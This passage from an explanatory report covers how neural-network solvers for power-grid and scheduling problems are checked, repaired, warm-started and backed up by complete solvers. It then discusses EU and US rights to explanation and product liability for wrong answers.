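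Operators can also repair an illegal plan directly. Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GridSFM*, describe a newer version of the network and a repair method called projection. The method sets the cost aside and looks for the legal plan closest to the network's proposal. If x̂ is the proposal, it solves

minimise ½‖x − x̂‖ subject to g(x) = 0 and h(x) ≤ 0

where g contains the power balances and h the limits on lines, voltages and power stations. On a grid with 10,000 nodes, after extra training on 100 solved examples, the repair succeeded in all 100 test cases, and 90 of them needed at most 45 steps. The repaired plans cost 0.57 per cent more than the optimum. Solving the full problem from a standard starting point took up to 295 steps for the quickest 90 cases.

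Repair can turn an illegal plan into a legal but poor one. On a grid with 6,470 nodes, Bhan and colleagues repaired proposals from GridSFM and from a simpler network, which took about the same number of steps. Both sets of repaired plans would pass a check of the constraints, but the simpler network's plans cost 32.9 per cent more than the optimum, compared with 2.0 per cent for GridSFM's.

Repair calls for caution, partly because the legal plans can form separate regions, and the nearest legal plan may be in a different region from the cheapest. Bhan and colleagues prove that if the proposal is close enough to the optimum, the repair has a unique result in the region containing the cheapest plan. The required closeness depends on the constraints around the optimum, which an operator usually doesn't know in advance, though she can still check whether the repaired plan is legal.

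Simpler constraints allow much faster repairs. *Optimization Learning* (2025) describes a network with small built-in repair steps for a version of the problem without AC equations. Suppose two power stations can produce up to 100 and 60 MW, the network proposes 70 and 30 MW, and demand is 120 MW. The plan is 20 MW short, and the stations have 60 MW of spare capacity between them. If each station uses a third of its spare capacity, they produce 80 and 40 MW, which meets demand exactly.

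*End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (2023) reports that, on grids with tens of thousands of nodes, this approach produced costs at least ten times closer to the optimum than competing methods did. The repair steps correct total supply and emergency reserves but not overloaded lines, because fixing one line can overload another.

Even a repaired plan may satisfy the constraints only approximately. Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, report a 40-fold speed-up with costs within 1 per cent of the optimum and an average constraint violation of about 0.0001. An operator has to decide how large a violation she can accept, and should check the largest violation as well as the average.

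### Starting a solver from the network's answer

If a plan is legal but expensive, or too far from legal for a simple repair, a conventional solver can use it as a starting point, known as a warm start.

Estimates of how much warm starts help vary widely. Bhan and colleagues report that warm starts reduced the median number of steps on a Texas grid by a factor of 7.6. Kemabonta and colleagues found that Ipopt ran 1.55 times as fast on their South Carolina grid and 1.12 times as fast on their Texas grid, though the Texas difference was not statistically significant. Without extra training, GridSFM's plans slowed Ipopt to about a quarter of its normal speed in South Carolina.

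Bhan and colleagues used a different version of the network from Kemabonta and colleagues, and counted steps instead of seconds. In the test by Kemabonta and colleagues, a better starting point could also speed Ipopt up only a little. Even when Ipopt started from its own finished solution, it ran only 1.17 times as fast in Texas and 1.49 times as fast in South Carolina.

Their speed-ups also leave out the time the network takes to produce the starting point. In South Carolina, the typical solving time fell from 0.58 to 0.36 seconds, but the network takes about 0.16 seconds, which removes most of the gain. In Texas, the solver takes 5.66 seconds and the network 1.32, for a total of 6.98 seconds, while Ipopt alone takes 6.63.

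Warm starts help more when the exact solution takes a long time. An operator has to choose which power stations to switch on before deciding how much each should produce, often without knowing future demand. *Neural Two-Stage Stochastic Optimization for Solving Unit Commitment Problem* (2025) reports that a method based on a neural network found a plan for 100 possible futures in 18.3 seconds. The commercial solver Gurobi took 1,724 seconds to find a plan of similar quality and 5,133 seconds to reach the optimum. When Gurobi started from the neural network's plan, it reached the optimum in 2,070 seconds.

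*Learning to Solve Two-Stage Stochastic Unit Commitment Problems with Quality Guarantees* (2026) combines a similar network with an exact method that repeatedly proposes a plan and corrects its estimate of later costs. The network alone was up to 1,570 times as fast as solving the full problem directly, but some of its plans were poor. The exact method then reduced the remaining optimality gaps to zero, so the operator can choose whether to spend the extra computing time on a guarantee.

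### Treating "no solution" as "unknown"

GridSFM also estimates whether a legal plan exists. After extra training on ten examples, it flagged 321 of the 500 South Carolina scenarios as impossible, but Ipopt found a plan for 311 of those. Without extra training, the network flagged all 500, and the versions trained on 100 or 1,000 examples flagged none.

An operator should therefore treat such a flag as "unknown". Another attempt may refute the flag by producing a legal plan, but even Ipopt can't confirm it, because Ipopt can fail when a solution exists. Kemabonta and colleagues treated the 12 scenarios on which Ipopt failed as impossible, but acknowledged that failure is only a stand-in for impossibility.

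A complete solver can determine whether a rota can meet all the staff's requests. If it runs out of time, the answer is still "unknown". The manager can then allow more time, or relax a rule and try again, but she shouldn't tell the staff that their requests are incompatible.

### How much time does a fallback save?

A common arrangement is to run the network, check its answer, and run a complete solver only if the check fails. If p is the probability that the network's answer passes, the expected time is

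network time + checking time + (1 − p) × solver time

Suppose the solver takes 10 seconds, the network and the check together take 1 second, and p is 0.7. The expected time is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 seconds. With these times, the arrangement is faster than running the solver alone whenever p is above 0.1.

If the network supplies no proofs, only a solution can pass the check. Suppose half the problems have no solution, and the network still solves 70 per cent of the others. Then p falls to 0.35, and the expected time rises to 1 + 0.65 × 10 = 7.5 seconds. Checking the solver's proofs as well would add to this time.

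The calculation assumes that the solver takes no longer than average on the problems the network gets wrong. Suppose instead that the solver takes 4 seconds on 70 per cent of problems and 24 seconds on the other 30 per cent, which still averages 10 seconds. If the network fails on exactly the slow ones, the expected time is 1 + 0.3 × 24 = 8.2 seconds instead of 4.

Failures cluster in this way on random SAT problems. With three literals per clause, large formulas almost always have solutions below about 4.27 clauses per variable, but the solutions get harder to find near that limit. Skenderi and colleagues estimate that on very large formulas NeuroSAT stops finding solutions at a ratio of about 3.8, and the best classical program at 4.2. With four literals per clause, the figures are at most 8.1 for NeuroSAT and 9.8 for the classical program. But the Sudokus that the Tiny Recursive Model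 failed to solve were no harder for a symbolic solver than the ones it solved. A hospital should therefore time the solver on the problems its own network actually fails.

*Machine Learning-Assisted Distribution System Network Reconfiguration Problem* (2024) contains enough data to apply the formula to a real task. The researchers trained a network to choose the positions of the switches in a local power grid, and a solver then calculated the power flow. This took about two seconds, compared with 34.2 for the original optimisation. However, only 80 of 250 predictions allowed voltages to stay within 10 per cent of their normal value. If an operator ran the original optimisation for the other 170, the expected time would be about

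2.31 + 0.68 × 34.2 = 25.6 seconds

which is a saving of a quarter, far less than a direct comparison of the two times suggests. When the researchers widened the limits to 12.5 per cent, 210 predictions passed, and the same calculation gives 7.1 seconds. But wider limits change the problem, and somebody has to decide whether the equipment can tolerate them.

Published speed-ups often leave out some of this work. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), networks that predicted every voltage were 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as a conventional solver, but their plans had small mismatches between supply and demand. Networks that left part of the calculation to a power-flow solver met all demand and were 40 to 140 times as fast as the conventional solver.

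Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) report in *GENCO* that another neural network for power grids ran up to 81 times faster than Ipopt. They also tested it on measurements from the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec. They point out that many studies run the neural network on a parallel graphics processor but the conventional solver on a single processor core. An operator who wants to use the formula should therefore measure both running times on her own machines.

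A network's confidence can help decide whether to try it. *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Exact Classical Solvers* (2025) notes that few solvers in everyday use contain learned parts, and predicts that future ones will return to fixed rules when confidence is low. Skipping an attempt that is likely to fail saves time, but a network can still be wrong when its confidence is high, so its answer needs the same check.

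### When there is no time for a complete solver

A robot or a car can't always wait for a complete solver. *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* (2023) describes a controller in which a network proposes a sequence of movements at each step and a program checks it. If the sequence fails, the controller continues with the last one that passed. This guarantees safety only if the controller starts with a safe plan and its model of the machine is accurate. A hospital can similarly extend last week's rota if that rota still satisfies the rules.

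*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes fallbacks for a robot that has no acceptable action. The robot first brakes, then tries to return to its last good position, then searches for a new plan with more options. If all of these fail, it calls a human operator and saves the data for retraining. The paper also proposes reporting how often the robot uses each fallback, because a robot that stays safe only by repeatedly stopping is of little use.

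This drawback appeared in an older test of a learned driving system. *SafetyNet* (2021) reports that a fallback cut collisions in simulation by 95 per cent and close calls by 40 per cent, but increased overly passive driving by 29.5 per cent.

### Correcting the encoding

A nurse may notice that her rota includes a shift she isn't allowed to work, or that a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) lists a rule that the hospital abolished last year. Planners can look for errors in advance by testing the encoded rules on past rotas. If the rules reject a rota that everyone agrees was acceptable, at least one rule is too strict. If they accept one that was clearly illegal, a rule is missing or too lax. A tool such as LeanCSP can provide a proof for common reformulations.

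Kemabonta and colleagues' test may include an encoding error in a conventional solver, PIPS. PIPS reported success on 494 of the South Carolina scenarios, but 98.8 per cent of its plans overloaded lines by the researchers' measure. The researchers do not explain why. PIPS may have correctly solved a version of the problem that encoded the line limits differently.

After correcting a rule, the hospital has to solve the problem again and review earlier answers, which is easier if it stored their certificates. A program can quickly check an old rota against the corrected rules. An old proof that no rota exists remains valid if it never used the faulty rule. Suppose the rule that Ben or Carla must work, which an earlier section added to F, was a typing error. The refutation used only the original four clauses, so there is still no rota. If the error was in one of those four, the old proof no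 longer shows that there is no rota. In either case, a network's verdict without a certificate would have to be checked from scratch.

If the network learned from solutions to the wrong encoding, its training data would need correcting as well as the input, and the network would then need retraining.

### A right to an explanation in Europe

People affected by a wrong answer usually can't rerun the solver, so they depend on the law to obtain an explanation and sometimes compensation. In the EU, the main right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a company makes a significant decision about someone entirely by automated means, that person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

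The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in a case about a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose the formula, the values it had used for her and a list of comparable scores.

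In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to a concise and easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The main purpose of the right is to let the person contest the decision, and even a complete and accurate formula may not enable them to do so.

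The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two more years. This resembles the contrastive explanations discussed earlier. A company can test such changes even on an opaque network by running it again with altered data.

A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. They also ruled that if the Austrian court confirmed that the result Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer differed from the result of the actual assessment, the company had to explain the difference.

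The right covers only personal data and decisions made solely by automated means, though the CJEU reads that condition broadly. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The right would probably not cover a rota that a manager seriously reviews before publishing.

### Has the AI Act's right been postponed?

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision using the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. If the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one does not require the decision to be fully automated.

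The trade association Leaseurope points out that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk. Annex III also covers some systems that make decisions about workers. Article 86 excludes safety systems for critical infrastructure such as power grids, so it would not help a household that lost power because of a faulty grid plan.

In 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's rules through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the general starting date is still 2 August 2026 and that the amendment postpones only certain obligations and systems.

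It is uncertain whether people can already use Article 86. The article is outside the chapter with the main high-risk rules, which suggests it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and an organisation could argue that no system has that status until the postponed rules apply. A cautious organisation would prepare now to give explanations.

### Compensation and the burden of proof

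An explanation doesn't compensate someone injured because of a wrong answer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defective products, expressly including software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while older products remain under the previous rules. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May.

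The directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work at all. It doesn't cover a refused phone contract, a driver's wasted afternoon or a hospital's extra overtime costs, if that is the only loss. But if a scheduling program assigns nobody trained to use a ventilator, although the hospital entered that requirement, and a patient is injured, the patient could claim compensation from the program's manufacturer.

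She would normally have to prove that the program was defective, that she was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm. Several rules make this easier:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If it refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if she shows that the program broke a mandatory safety rule designed to prevent such harm, or that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use injured her.
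- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided that she shows they are likely.

The manufacturer can challenge each of these presumptions. According to DataGuidance's summary of the directive's introduction, the patient can show that proof is excessively difficult without having to explain how that particular AI system works.

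These rules affect the four kinds of error differently. A rota that breaks an entered safety rule looks like an obvious malfunction, because a simple check would have caught it. A false "no solution" could also be a defect, for example if it delays an ambulance. An unnecessarily long ambulance route is harder to judge. The directive does not treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists, so the extra length would not be enough without evidence that the program was less safe than people could expect. If the hospital mistyped the rule, the program may have no defect, and the patient would probably have to bring a claim against the hospital under national law.

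A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The developer of a neural solver might therefore argue that nobody understands how the network works. That argument looks weak for an illegal rota, since a checker can find the error without looking inside the network. It could be stronger for a harmful error that no available test could have revealed.

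### How American law differs

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's right to an explanation, but in lending, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific main reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires those reasons to reflect the factors the lender actually considered, and does not allow the lender to say only that the applicant's score was too low.

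This right applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a human reviewer. But it covers only credit, and applicants learn the main reasons for the decision, not necessarily how different data would have changed it. A nurse with a complaint about her rota would have to look for a right in employment law or her contract.

American product liability is mostly state law. Claimants can usually demand relevant documents from a manufacturer, and many state courts let a jury infer a defect from certain malfunctions. Courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, whereas the EU directive defines it as one.

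### Would a proof log or a MUS be enough?

None of these laws mentions proof logs or minimal unsatisfiable subsets, so any answer is an inference from their wording.

A proof log alone would probably not satisfy the GDPR. It is close to the detailed description of every step that the CJEU considered insufficient, and most people could not read it. A MUS in the hospital's own words would be much better. With that and a list of possible corrections, a nurse could see which rules conflict and what change would make a rota possible. The explanation would also have to list which of her personal data the solver used.

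The words "actually applied" may be an obstacle, because a MUS does not describe the solver's search. For a complete solver this may not matter, because the encoded rules are the principles that decide whether a rota exists. This argument is weaker if a network made the decision and another program found the MUS afterwards. The hospital should then disclose that, and state which program's answer it relied on.

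A MUS can't explain a choice that the rules left open, such as Ben's Monday shift. The hospital would have to tell him that the solver's choice was arbitrary. For Article 86, the hospital could describe the solver's role, the rules that mattered and any choice the manager made. Under Regulation B, a lender could use a MUS to identify reasons for a refusal, but it would have to make sure they were the main reasons for its actual decision.

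In a claim for compensation, a proof log could help the manufacturer show that a verdict followed from the rules the hospital entered. The dispute would then be about whether those rules were right. The log would not prove that the program was safe in other respects, such as how it warned users about missing rules.

The directive requires a manufacturer to disclose evidence it has, so the disclosure rule does not by itself require it to log every answer. But if the lack of a log makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the patient can show that a defect is likely, the court must presume one. The manufacturer would then have to rebut that presumption without the log.
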